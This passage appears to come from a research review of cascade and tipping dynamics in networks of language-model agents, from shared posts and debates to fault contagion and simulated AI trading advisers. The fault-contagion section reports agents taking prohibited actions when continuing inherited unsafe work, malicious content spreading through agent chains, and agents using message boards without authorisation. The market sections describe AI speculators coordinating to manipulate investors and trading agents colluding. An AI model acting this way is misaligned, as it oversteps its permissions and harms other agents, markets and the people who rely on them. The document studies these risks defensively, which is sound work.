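Such a test has to be large. Suppose 100 agents read each comment and x is 0.16, near the lower threshold. Each reader then writes an average of 0.0016 extra posts. If 5% of agents would have posted in the next hour anyway, detecting the difference with 80% probability takes about 300,000 readings with the comment visible and another 300,000 with it hidden. Moltbook had enough traffic for this in its busiest weeks, but only its operator could have run the test.

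## Experiments on networks of language-model agents

In a laboratory population, researchers can control what an agent reads before it writes, which outside researchers could not do on Moltbook, and they can ask an agent the same question thousands of times. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured how a single agent responds to a post and used the result to predict how far the post would spread among 1,000 agents. The predictions were close, including for the tipping point, where a few more starting agents turn a small cascade into one that covers most of the network. A single value of n could not have produced these predictions, because an agent's response depended on the post, how many contacts the agent had and how many of those contacts had already shared the post.

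### From one agent to a thousand

Each decision in the simulation is a separate query to mistral:7b, a small language model that anyone can download. The model plays a social media user who wants to maximise engagement. It receives a post, along with the information that m of the k accounts the user follows support it, and must answer YES or NO to whether it would share the post. The agents have no memory, so they can base each decision only on the post and these two numbers.

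A randomly chosen fraction of the agents has already shared the post at the start. In each round, agents decide again whether to share it if they see that more of their contacts have done so than before. Sharing is permanent, and the cascade ends when a round adds no new sharers.

Baumann and Starnini used three kinds of network. Two of them connect agents at random, with an average of two contacts per agent in one and five in the other. In the third, each new agent connects to three existing ones and tends to pick those with many contacts, which creates hubs. Most agents in this network have three to five contacts, but the best connected has 155.

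The prediction takes four steps:

1. For each post and each combination of m and k, query the model 200 times. The share of YES answers is f(m, k). Covering agents with up to 155 contacts took about two million queries per post.
2. Calculate the probability that an agent has shared by the time m of its contacts have. It gets a new chance with each additional sharer, so this is F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]. With probabilities of 0.2 at the first sharer and 0.5 at the second, F is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.
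3. Find the probability q that a given contact is a sharer. A contact either started as one or was persuaded by its own other contacts, so q = ρ + (1 − ρ)A(q), where ρ is the starting share and A(q) averages F over the network. Begin with q = 0 and recalculate until q stops changing.
4. Use q to calculate the share of all agents that end up sharing.

The tipping point comes from step 3. With few starting agents, the calculation settles at a low q. As ρ rises, the low solution can disappear, and then q runs on to a much higher one. The table gives the starting share at which the predicted cascade first reaches half of the agents:

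| Post | Random network, 2 contacts on average | Random network, 5 contacts on average | Network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| "Migration must be limited." | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| "The police should be defunded." | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| "Migration must be stopped." | Above 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |

Baumann and Starnini then ran the cascades by querying the model live for every decision. On the random network with five contacts, the tipping point ranged from 5.9% to 20.6% depending on the post, a factor of 3.5. On the network with hubs, it ranged from 5.6% to 14.7%, a factor of 2.6. The predictions were almost exact for the first network and a little over one percentage point too low for the second. On the sparsest network, only the gun post had a tipping point, while cascades for the other posts grew smoothly with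 the number of starting agents.

Close agreement is unsurprising, since an agent without memory can respond only to what the measurement recorded. Omitting information from the measurement gave a more useful finding. Baumann and Starnini repeated the prediction with a single response curve, averaged over agents with different numbers of contacts. On the network with hubs, the predicted tipping point was then 1% or less for every post.

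The average failed because agents with many contacts shared once a smaller fraction of those contacts had. An agent with 20 contacts had a 50% chance of sharing once about 30% of them had. For an agent with 152 contacts, around 10% was enough. The average gave every number of contacts equal weight, so agents with ten or more contacts accounted for 94% of the average but only 11% of the population.

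### The threshold with three contacts

Whether a post can spread from a tiny start is easiest to calculate on a network where every agent has three contacts. An agent that one sharer has reached can pass the post on to its two other contacts. Each of those sees one sharer among three accounts, so it shares with probability f(1, 3), and

n = 2 × f(1, 3).

For the gun post, f(1, 3) was 0.82, so each new sharer leads to 1.64 more on average. For the post about the police, f(1, 3) was 0.23, which gives an average of 0.46. The averages for the two migration posts were lower still, at 0.40 and 0.04. On an endless network of this kind, a single starting agent would set off a growing cascade of the gun post in about 99% of cases. With the police post, a single starting agent would lead to an average of 2.3 sharers, including itself.

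The model, prompt and network are the same in both cases, and changing one sentence moves the population across the threshold. An n measured on one kind of content is therefore weak evidence of n for another. Baumann and Starnini did not test whether the gun post keeps its high value when reworded, so the difference may come from the phrasing as much as from the subject.

### Why a single n fails

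In a Hawkes process, the effects of separate events simply add up. Here the second sharer an agent sees can matter much more than the first. Suppose that an agent with three contacts shares with probability 0.23 when it sees one sharer and, if it declined then, with probability 0.9 when it sees a second. At the start of a cascade n is 0.46. Later, some of the agents that a new sharer reaches have already seen one. If they make up a share y of those reached, then

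n = 2 × [0.23(1 − y) + 0.9y] = 0.46 + 1.34y,

which passes 1 when y reaches 40%. Tests with one starting agent at a time would almost never get that far, and they would all suggest a safe population.

On the random network with two contacts per agent, each new sharer of the gun post leads to 0.79 others on average, counting only agents who can be persuaded by a single sharing contact. If that number stayed fixed, 16 starting agents would lead to at most about 170 sharers. The full theory predicts that 16 starting agents tip the network and about 730 agents end up sharing. In the live simulations, it took about 30 starting agents to reach half of the network, which is more than predicted but still very few.

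The theory has a quantity similar to n that changes during the cascade. This quantity, g, is the average number of further links to sharers that one additional link to a sharer creates. A small disturbance grows by a factor of 1/(1 − g), the same formula as for the average cluster size. At the tipping point g reaches 1, as n did in the E-mini calculation with vanishing buy orders.

### Claims, wording and what each agent reads

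A second experiment shows that a prediction can be badly wrong when it averages over content. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, Fukushima (2026) studied groups of 32 agents that debate for eight rounds whether a claim is true, with each agent reading only some of the other 31. Fukushima used 31,824 single queries to the model llama3.1:8b to measure how much each message for or against the correct answer shifted an agent's judgement.

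From these measurements, Fukushima predicted that a wrong consensus would become impossible if agents read fewer than 6.4 messages each on average. The prediction failed when tested in a set of 1,414 debates. The correct side won less than half the time from every starting position, and won only 28% to 45% of debates when three quarters of the agents began with the correct answer.

The measured weights of the messages were sound. The error came from using an average across claims for the probability that an agent would give the correct answer before reading anything. In the calibration, this probability varied between claims by about as much as the difference between 15% and 85%, and for the claims in the debates it was lower than the average Fukushima had used. With each claim's own probability, the same weights reproduced the results. Predictions made this way for a second model of similar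 size were right in 15 of 16 conditions.

Reversing a claim's wording showed that the first model's answers favoured whatever the claim asserted, true or false. Fukushima did not detect this tendency in a model with 70 billion parameters, almost nine times as many as the first. But larger models may be more prone to cascades in other ways. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that agents built on models of 70 billion parameters or more agreed with one another over 99.9% of the time and corrected less than 0.1% of errors. For small models the figures were about 90% and 20%. Agents that share a model could agree without influencing one another, but those built on the larger models corrected almost no errors, which is a reason not to assume that Baumann and Starnini's numbers apply to stronger models.

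### Where the first agents sit

Baumann and Starnini chose their starting agents at random. Passaro, Flint and colleagues tested how much the starting agents' positions in the network matter in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026). In their simulations, pairs of agents each choose one of two words and try to match, and the population gradually settles on a convention. The agents choose according to probabilities extracted from four language models, which makes it feasible to simulate populations of up to 100,000.

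Once 10,000 agents had settled on one word, the team replaced some of them with committed agents, which always said the other word. It then measured the share of committed agents needed for the whole population to switch in half of the runs. On the network with the largest hubs, the median share was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest contacts. An attacker or a faulty update could therefore have the same effect by reaching 300 well-connected agents as by reaching 1,600 random ones.

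For most of the models, these networks were easier to tip than a population in which every agent can meet every other. Laboratory tests usually use such fully mixed populations, so they may make agents look more robust than they will be in use. Sparse networks also took up to twelve times as long to agree on a convention, so a network that settles slowly can still be easy to tip.

### Do teams of agents work near the critical point?

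Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, make the most direct argument that agent populations run close to criticality. They recorded 1.5 million interactions in teams of 8 to 512 agents working on coding, planning and reasoning tasks. Their unit of analysis is the claim, an intermediate result that other agents can split into subtasks, revise, contradict or merge with other claims.

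In Venkatesh and Cui's model, λ is the average number of new claims that agents generate from a claim they take up, so it corresponds to n and has the same threshold at 1. Agents prefer claims that have already attracted attention, which keeps some cascades going, but limits on context, messages and task depth eventually stop them. They conclude that coordination "operates near criticality but remains finite".

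They infer this from cascade sizes. Most cascades were small, the largest had 1,320 events, and a power law with a cut-off fitted the sizes better than the alternatives. But the fitted exponent was 2.22, whereas the simplest critical branching process has an exponent of 1.5. A cascade ten times as large is about 32 times as rare with an exponent of 1.5 and about 166 times as rare with an exponent of 2.22, and the cut-off makes large cascades rarer still.

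A preference for popular claims can produce a heavy tail even when λ is not close to 1. The largest cascades grew with team size, as near-critical cascades would, but larger teams also received larger sets of tasks, which could also explain the growth. The records link each claim to its parents, so counting how many new claims each claim led to would test whether λ is close to 1 much better than the shape of the distribution does.

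The large cascades were also less productive. In the most intense group of runs, 68% failed, and the failures involved more contradiction and less merging. A population might need some triggering to solve a hard problem, so pushing λ as low as possible could make it worse at solving such problems.

### Agents that answer too readily

A population of agents can become inactive even if its members have a strong tendency to respond. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?*, Miao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents the roles and email histories of real people, including 149 from the energy company Enron, and compared the simulated traffic with the real traffic. When the program activated agents every three hours, they soon stopped starting conversations, and activity collapsed. When a tenth of the participants sent real messages at scheduled times, activity continued, but the other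 agents wrote more than the people they represented.

In Hawkes-process terms, the agents had almost no baseline rate, and a process with a baseline of zero and an n below 1 eventually stops producing events. The collapse therefore suggests that n was below 1 even though the agents were over-responsive. Miao and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful makes them too eager to reply. The set-up also matters, since fewer than one comment in ten on Moltbook drew a reply.

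Waking all agents at the same moments increased the excess. The simulation became more realistic when a Hawkes process fitted to the earlier emails set each agent's waking times. That fit describes when people sent emails, so it doesn't estimate n for the agents.

### Overload and the ratio of capacity to population

Agents can also overwhelm a shared resource without exchanging messages. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents built on very small language models compete for a resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time. In each round, an agent saw how many had recently tried to use the resource and decided whether to try. Those that tried won if demand stayed within capacity; otherwise, those that held back won.

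Johnson compared five kinds of population in which agents shared a resource with limited capacity. In the simplest, each agent decided at random whether to try to use the resource. The more sophisticated ones combined different models, learning from past rounds and, at the top level, groups of agents with similar strategies. The simplest population overloaded the resource least often when capacity was below about half the number of agents. The ranking reversed above that point, and the sophisticated populations almost never overloaded the resource once capacity exceeded about 60% of the number of agents. The crossover was in the same place in checks with 11 and 15 agents.

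Johnson explains the crossover by the size of the groups. The seven agents typically split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent left over. Members of a group tend to act together, and three simultaneous requests overload a resource that can serve two but not one that can serve five. In Johnson's example, a city with seven electric cars and two charging points should give the cars identical simple software, but with five charging points it would gain from diverse models that learn.

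When the resource had room for only one agent, the most sophisticated population overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds. Independent agents that each try with probability 1/7 would overload it in 26%. Part of this gap comes from the design, because Johnson set the independent agents' probability of trying equal to the ratio of capacity to population. The learning agents did not know the capacity and had to discover it by exceeding it, which puts them at a disadvantage when the capacity is low.

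This kind of overload can occur without a high n. As in the crowding model of sub-second crashes, the agents respond together to a shared record, and their actions add to that record. Counting messages between agents would not detect this loop, but the capacity and the number of agents are known before the system starts.

### Faults that spread and agents that recover

For faults and unsafe conduct, the usual measure is the reproduction number R, the average number of agents to which one affected agent passes the fault. Unlike the sharers in Baumann and Starnini's networks, an affected agent can recover, for example by noticing the error or because an operator resets it. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, write

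R = (λ/γ) × q,

where λ is now the rate at which an affected agent hands work to others, γ is the rate of recovery and q is the probability that a recipient adopts the fault and can pass it on. With several types of agent, R is the spectral radius of the corresponding matrix. Suppose an affected agent hands on work three times an hour, stays affected for two hours and persuades a quarter of the recipients:

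| Situation | Handoffs before recovery | Share of recipients that adopt the fault | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 25% | 1.5 |
| Agents recover in one hour | 3 | 25% | 0.75 |
| Recipients are half as receptive | 6 | 12.5% | 0.75 |
| Original faults are half as common | 6 | 25% | 1.5 |

Making original faults rarer doesn't change R, and a large population will produce some faults however rare they are. If each decision independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one fault in 10,000 decisions is 63%.

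*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) shows that R grows with the number of contacts per agent when each link carries a fixed amount of traffic. If each agent instead divides a fixed number of messages among its contacts, adding links leaves R unchanged in a population of similar agents.

With fixed traffic per link, safety can conflict with accuracy. In one of their examples, each of 32 agents judges correctly 65% of the time and must poll at least 16 neighbours to reach 90% accuracy. If an affected agent contacts each neighbour 0.12 times on average before recovering and a third of those contacts succeed, R is 0.64 with 16 neighbours and stays below 1 with up to 24. If two thirds succeed, R is 1.28 with 16 neighbours, so no network of this kind can reach 90% accuracy and keep R below 1.

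Niu and colleagues tested how extra links affect the spread of a false claim among six copies of the model grok-4.3, one of which began with the claim. That agent directly persuaded an average of 0.67 others when each agent had two contacts, 1.33 when each had four, and 1.67 when each had five. At each number of contacts, one third of the agents exposed to the claim adopted it, so the increase came entirely from reaching more agents.

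With five contacts, the claim reached everyone in the first round and could spread no further, so the first-round average of 1.67 does not establish that the spread was supercritical. The query also included each source's reliability. In all 420 decisions, agents either followed the more reliable source or, when the two were equally reliable, answered that they were unsure. The experiment therefore confirms how the network passes on an error but provides little evidence of how easily agents would believe one in ordinary use.

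Published thresholds are also hard to compare, because the matrices behind them count different things. *Contagion Networks* (2026) sets each agent's influence on itself at 1, so the spectral radius exceeds 1 as soon as all the agents influence one another even slightly. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) likewise includes errors that persist from one round to the next. Suppose a contact passes on its error with probability 0.1 per round, each agent has four contacts, and half of the affected agents recover in each round. The number affected then changes by a factor of 1 − 0.5 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.9 per round, while R is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The growth factor crosses 1 when R does, but otherwise the two have different values.

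Many agent teams run for a fixed number of steps, so an error stops spreading when the run ends, even if each step enlarges it. For such teams, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how much of an input error each agent passes on and multiplied these effects along the workflow. They then ranked test conditions by how much the final answer should change. Across six types of workflow, the predicted ranking had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a direct statistical fit. As with the shared posts, measurements of individual agents predicted much of what the group did.

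The evidence on unsafe conduct covers only one step of a cascade. Wu and colleagues gave agents 20 tasks in which one of the available actions was prohibited. Four systems took the prohibited action in 0% to 5% of tasks under normal conditions, but in 40% to 95% when they inherited unsafe work and had to continue it. All four also did more harm when continuing such work than when directly asked for the same action.

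These figures measure how susceptible the agents are, but the experiment did not observe a cascade. If every agent that did harm also passed the unsafe work on, between 1.05 and 2.5 handoffs per affected agent would bring R to 1. The experiment did not measure whether agents pass such work on, how many others they would reach or how soon they would recover. Wu and colleagues also used a modified model to write the unsafe work, so work that an agent left behind naturally might be less persuasive. Each system attempted each task only once per condition, and a system that did no harm in 20 tasks could still have a true rate of almost 14%.

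In simulations, deliberately malicious content has spread through longer chains of agents. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), it passed through as many as eight agents in succession and reached 60% to 80% of the agents in larger populations. Outside the laboratory, Wu and colleagues point to incidents in 2026 in which OpenAI agents used shared message boards without authorisation, but the reports do not establish how much of that activity came from agents triggering one another.

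## Simulated markets with AI advisers and traders

AI agents that manage money can affect one another without exchanging messages, because each agent's trades move the prices the others see. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a stock market in which AI advisers manage the portfolios of many clients. Market-wide sell-offs came mainly from advisers applying similar risk rules at the same time. Spreading the clients over more AI models did not reduce these sell-offs, but varying the risk rules roughly halved them. Most of the selling seems to have been a response to common shocks, since the feedback from falling prices to further sales was weak. This result depends on how readily other investors keep buying, and nobody has checked the simulation against live trading by AI agents.

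### How the advisers trade

A few thousand advisers, one per client, trade 20 stocks. In the standard setting they manage 5% of the market. Each trading day has four steps:

1. Every adviser forms a view of how the stocks will perform. Part of the view is common to all AI models, part is specific to one provider's model, and part is specific to the client. Advisers also expect recent price moves to continue.
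2. If the client talks to the adviser that day, the adviser updates its target portfolio. The chance of a conversation is 10% when the market has not moved and 25% after a move of one standard deviation.
3. The adviser checks risk, whether or not the client has been in touch. Half of the advisers have a volatility target, which makes them sell shares when prices have recently swung too much. Three in ten have a drawdown rule, which halves the client's shareholding once the portfolio is more than 15% below its peak.
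4. The adviser trades immediately to close any sizeable gap between the portfolio and its target.

The advisers' combined trades then move prices. Other investors absorb about 5% of the outstanding buying or selling per day. The effect on the price grows with the square root of what remains, so four times as much selling lowers the price only twice as far. The effect is larger when prices are volatile.

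Some inputs come from real data, but several of those that matter most are assumptions:

| Input | Standard value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Stock returns before the advisers trade | 8,312 days for 20 large US companies, reshuffled in blocks of about 20 days | Real prices, 1990–2022 |
| Providers' shares of clients | 80.5%, 10.9%, 5.9%, 1.8% and 1.0% | Worldwide chatbot use, September 2026 |
| Similarity of different providers' models | 48% of the variance in their views is common | Experiment on seven language models |
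| Trading volume | The whole market changes hands once a year | Within the US range for 2015–2019 |
| Client-specific part of a view | 40% of the variance | Assumption |
| Advisers with each risk rule | 50% and 30% | Assumption; existing funds use similar rules |
| Advisers' share of the market | 5%, varied from 1% to 15% | Scenario |

Kohli's main measure is tail liquidation. The advisers' own trades push the market down by more than this amount in only 1% of five-day periods. Tail liquidation was 0.62% when advisers managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5%, and 2.16% at 15%. These figures are noisy, as the standard setting gave 1.95% in another set of runs. Overall volatility rose only from 19.5% a year without advisers to 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market, so a supervisor watching only volatility would have missed the risk.

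### The share of the market at which feedback diverges

Kohli derives a feedback multiplier for the simpler case of linear price impact, where the price falls in proportion to the amount sold. The derivation assumes a rule like the portfolio insurance that institutions used before the crash of October 1987. Each portfolio has a floor value, and the adviser holds shares worth m times the amount by which the portfolio exceeds its floor.

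Take a portfolio of $100 with a floor of $80 and m = 3. The adviser holds 3 × $20 = $60 in shares. If share prices fall 10%, the shares are worth $54 and the portfolio $94. The target is now 3 × $14 = $42, so the adviser sells $12. In general, a small relative price fall leads to sales, as a fraction of the portfolio, of ε times that fall, where

ε = (m − 1) × e = 2 × 0.6 = 1.2

and e is the fraction of the portfolio in shares.

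These sales lower the price again. Let α be the advisers' share of the market, π the fraction of their money that follows the rule, and L the percentage fall in price when investors sell 1% of the market. Each fall then causes a further fall κ times as large, with

κ = α × π × ε × L.

κ is the gain of this loop, so an initial fall grows to 1/(1 − κ) times its size, and the total diverges when κ reaches 1. The critical share is therefore

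α* = 1/(π × ε × L).

Suppose that half of the advisers' money follows the rule and that L is 5. (At Kohli's standard trading volume, linear impact gives about this value for a stock that typically moves 2% a day.) Then κ = 3α:

| Advisers' share of the market | κ | Total fall after an initial fall of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15 | 1.2% |
| 10% | 0.30 | 1.4% |
| 20% | 0.60 | 2.5% |
| 30% | 0.90 | 10% |
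| 33.3% | 1 | No limit |

The critical share depends heavily on the rule. With m = 5 and the same floor, the adviser holds $100 in stock and sells $40 of it after the price falls 10%. That raises ε to 4 and lowers the critical share to 10%.

κ combines the same two factors as Garcia Seuma's n for Hyperliquid: the price impact of sales and the sales that a lower price forces.

The full simulation had no critical share in the range Kohli tested, because with square-root impact each additional sale moves the price less than the one before. Even with linear impact, risk rules for every adviser and a market share of 20%, the estimated κ reached only 0.06, which enlarges a shock by about 6%. One reason is that the simulated rules respond to volatility or to a 15% loss, not to every small decline. The estimate may also be too low, because it measures how trading responds to the previous day's return,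 whereas a volatility target can lead to sales after large moves in either direction.

Stability also depends on other investors staying in the market. In one variation, Kohli let the day's trades move prices up to twice as far when the market was turbulent. Raising that limit to three times made one of three simulated markets collapse, as the advisers pushed prices further and further from their starting values. So the lack of a critical share in the standard setting is weak evidence that a real market has none.

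### Two independent investors, but one wave of selling

However many clients they serve, the advisers' views vary together about as much as those of two independent investors. The chance that two random clients use the same provider is the sum of the squared provider shares, which is 0.66. The average correlation between two clients' views is then

0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49.

The factor of 0.6 removes the client-specific part, 0.48 is the part common to all models, and the last term adds the similarity between clients of one provider. With very many clients, the client-specific parts average out and about 49% of the variance remains, the same as after averaging 1/0.49, or 2.0, independent views. Ten equal providers would raise the number of independent views to 3.1, and an unlimited number of small providers would raise it only to 3.5. Personalisation has a larger effect, since the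 number would be 6.1 if the client-specific part were 80% instead of the assumed 40%.

This similarity did not increase market-wide selling, because the advisers' ordinary views are mostly about which stocks to prefer. If they all favour one company over another, they sell shares in the second to buy shares in the first, and the market as a whole hardly moves. A volatility target instead makes an adviser sell all kinds of shares for cash, and all the advisers see the same volatility and use the same risk model.

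When advisers had strong views, tail liquidation was lower with a single provider (1.44%) than with fully independent views (2.05%). Kohli attributes this to square-root price impact, under which a general sale moves prices less if advisers have already pushed stocks in opposite directions. The relationship between concentration and tail liquidation largely disappeared under linear impact.

Sharing a model does matter when the model is wrong about the whole market. Kohli made advisers falsely pessimistic for five days and measured how far the resulting trades pushed the market down. When every provider had the error, the market fell about 1.2%, whether there was one dominant provider or ten equal ones. When only one provider had it, the market fell 1.05% if that provider served 80% of clients, 0.67% if it served 40% and 0.19% if it served 10%.

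To see how much the constant activity of AI advisers contributes, Kohli compared them with a periodic service that had the same views but reviewed each client only every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. Tail liquidation was 1.47 to 1.90 times as high with the AI advisers, depending on their share of the market. At a 5% share, the ratio was 1.82 ± 0.79. The periodic service also tolerated larger deviations from the target portfolio and ignored clients' reactions to market moves, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered most.

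The size of the advisers' simultaneous trades seems to matter much more than the feedback between them. Kohli built an index from market volatility, price impact, κ and the variability of the advisers' combined trading. Across 80 simulated markets not used to fit it, the index explained 56% of the variation in later tail liquidation. It explained just as much without κ, and the concentration of providers explained none of the variation.

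### Which remedies worked

Kohli tested each remedy on the same clients, views and underlying returns as the standard setting. The ranges are 95% intervals:

| Remedy | Change in tail liquidation |
|---|---|
| Three equal providers | +2% (± 5) |
| Ten equal providers | 0% (± 5) |
| Client-specific part of views raised to 60% | +3% (± 3) |
| Client-specific part raised to 80% | +6% (± 3) |
| Random noise added to views, at 0.5, 1 or 2 times their standard deviation | 0% (± 3), +3% (± 4), +12% (± 4) |
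| Trades spread over 2, 5 or 10 days | −10% (± 8), −24% (± 6), −36% (± 10) |
| Risk rules varied between advisers, moderately or fully | −43% (± 17), −52% (± 6) |
| Advisers' combined trading capped at 15%, 10% or 5% of daily volume | −27% (± 9), −35% (± 4), −59% (± 8) |
| Fully varied rules, trades over five days and a 10% cap | −63% (± 4) |
| The same three, plus ten providers and 60% client-specific views | −62% (± 8) |

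Varying the risk rules provided most of the benefit of the three-part combination. The cap applied only when the advisers' combined trading would exceed twice the capped amount. The tightest cap alone came close to matching the combination, but it limited trading on 54% of days, compared with 0.7% for the 10% cap used in the combination. Adding noise to views backfired because advisers traded constantly on the noise. At the highest noise level, this cost clients the equivalent of 2.3 percentage points of return a year. The combination had no reliable cost or benefit for clients.

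The more effective remedy depended on the advisers' risk rule. When every adviser had only a volatility target, varying the rules cut tail liquidation by 65% and spreading trades over five days cut it by 19%. Spreading trades cannot remove the volatility that all the advisers respond to, but varying the rules makes them respond at different times. When every adviser had only a drawdown rule, spreading trades cut tail liquidation by 34%, while varying the rules had no clear effect because clients already reached the 15% loss at different times, as some held more shares than others.

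The combination reduced tail liquidation by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative assumptions about prices and advisers, and by 61% when advisers held strong views. With strong views, having ten equal providers changed tail liquidation by +10% (± 10), and making views more personal changed it by +17% (± 7). The cap also worked with noisy totals that protected clients' privacy, as long as the totals covered at least a million clients.

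### Language models with the same information

Kohli's advisers follow fixed rules and are not language models. The 48% figure for their common views comes from Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, who gave seven language models the same 64 market scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between the price and the stock's true value. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Averaging over an unlimited number of similar models would reduce that only to 0.010, because the models tended to deviate in the same direction.

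More capable models were more alike. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, but this result is weak because only three of the 21 pairs of models shared one.

Ross and colleagues then let language models trade a single stock alongside programs that bought and sold at random. The stock's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. The price stayed closer to the true value when more language models took part, so acting alike helped as long as the models had good information.

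In the next test, every language model read eight comments per round claiming that its estimate of the true value was 25% to 30% too high. When language models made up the whole market, the average pricing error reached five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were mixed. The shared comments were a common shock, and the experiment did not measure how much one model's trades triggered another's.

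Language models also appear to make very similar forecasts. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, cite a finding that ten models in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. By the formula behind Kohli's figure of two investors, this implies an average correlation of about 0.68. Wang and Saxena also used language models' measured decisions in a simulated market to find how many agents it takes for correlated decisions to cause a crash.

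### Agents that learn to follow the herd

An agent's objective can matter as much as the model behind it. Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three kinds of agent on about two years of hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies. A cautious agent sought steady returns, a manipulator earned a bonus for trading frequently, and a herd-follower earned a bonus for following recent price moves. The herd-follower had the most frequent but shortest spells of heavy losses, and the manipulator had the fewest but longest.

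Each agent traded alone and could not move prices, so by design no agent could trigger another. The results also come from only one training run per configuration and from reading charts by eye. In two of the runs, the cautious agent learned to hold nothing.

*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026), a follow-up by the lead author, adds the missing interaction in a mathematical model. It compares a market where traders follow the last price move with one where they trade against it. If traders' push on the price equals one standard deviation of the news, a run of falling prices lasts 6.3 periods on average in the first market and 1.2 in the second, although both are equally volatile. Counting how often consecutive price moves go in the same direction distinguishes the two markets. In a real market, however, news that arrives in stages could also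 produce repeated moves in one direction without any feedback.

Aldridge then lets profit-seeking agents choose whether to follow the herd, oppose it or stay out. In this model, opposing the herd always loses money, and following it is more profitable when more agents do so. In one example, almost all agents dropped out when 15% followed the herd at first, but 98% ended up following it when 40% did. The widespread herding lengthened the average run of falling prices from 2.6 to 3.6 periods.

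Market makers would take the other side of trades to earn the spread, but they can all leave at once. In another example, market makers withdrew when trend-following capital crossed a threshold and returned only after it fell about 60% below that level.

Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School have shown how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026). The speculators could start a cascade that these investors then enlarge through their own trading, so testing the speculators alone might reveal little about the danger.

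### Would a greater variety of models help?

Ross and colleagues doubt that more providers would solve the problem, because they hold that capable models act alike whichever company builds them and that this similarity creates the risk. Kohli also doubts it, because in Kohli's simulation the similarity of ordinary views did not increase market-wide selling, so reducing it could not help much. Kohli does think more providers would help if one failed or an attacker compromised it. Nagaraj and Lee think diversification cannot remove the risk from a shared foundation model, and Kohli replies that prevention should target synchronised rules instead of model choice alone.

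Neither study rules out a benefit from mixing models. Ross and colleagues did not simulate a market with different language models trading together, and their theory implies that mixing model families removes part of the correlation. Kohli also recommends model diversity to reduce crowding in individual stocks, but the evidence is limited. Using ten equal providers reduced one measure of crowding by 5% when advisers had strong views and had no clear effect otherwise.

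Varying what agents do has better support as a way to limit crashes than varying who supplies their models. In the crowding model of sub-second crashes, adding programs with strategies opposed to the most popular ones made crashes much smaller. Varied risk rules had a similar effect in Kohli's simulation. However, Aldridge's result suggests that agents that all seek profit may learn to follow the herd even if they start with different models.

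### What remains untested in live markets

Regulators have become more worried as AI agents have spread. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The Bank is also running simulations focused on herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

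Each of Hall's three dangers appears in at least one of these studies, but none of the simulations combines all three. Kohli's simulation has no market makers who can choose to leave and no speculators who trade ahead of the advisers. Market makers could dampen the sell-offs or worsen them by withdrawing, so it is unclear whether leaving them out makes the simulated sell-offs too large or too small.

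Kohli acknowledges that data on trading by AI advisers do not yet exist at scale. The simulated market reproduces the volatility and occasional extreme moves of real stocks even without advisers, because it uses real returns, so this match does not test whether the advisers behave realistically. The index that explained 56% of the variation in tail liquidation has been tried only on simulated markets with similar rules for price impact.

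Another weakness of Kohli's replays of past crashes is that they may overstate how much selling AI advisers would add. In the replay of 2020, advisers managing 10% of the market deepened the crash from 39.7% to about 48%. But real prices in 2020 already reflected sales by funds with volatility targets, so AI advisers would add less selling if they replaced such funds instead of joining them. In the replay of 2008, the advisers made the market's low slightly shallower, because they sold early and bought back before it.

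Returns in the cryptocurrency data that Aldridge and colleagues used showed no significant tendency to continue or reverse from one hour to the next. This is evidence against strong net feedback at that time scale, but not against cascades that last seconds or minutes. The data also do not show which trades came from AI agents.

A provider's outage could offer a better test. If one company's model went offline during a volatile hour, researchers could compare its clients' trades with those of similar clients of other providers. Brokers could also spread the trades of randomly chosen clients over several days and measure how much the selling overlaps. To estimate κ, researchers would still need to know how far those sales move the price and how much the lower price makes other advisers sell.

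## Circuit breakers for populations of AI agents

In Kohli's simulated market, capping the advisers' combined trades made sell-offs smaller. Engineers of large computer networks have used similar caps for years, because programs that automatically retry failed requests can keep a service overloaded long after the original fault is gone. Their experience favours limiting triggered actions in advance over halting everything once damage appears. A September 2026 simulation of purchasing agents supports the same choice. A shared budget held losses to about half of what the owner would tolerate, while a breaker with delayed information let them reach more than twice that level. The proposals for breakers on live populations of agents are mostly outlines, without thresholds or test results.

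### How one request becomes 64

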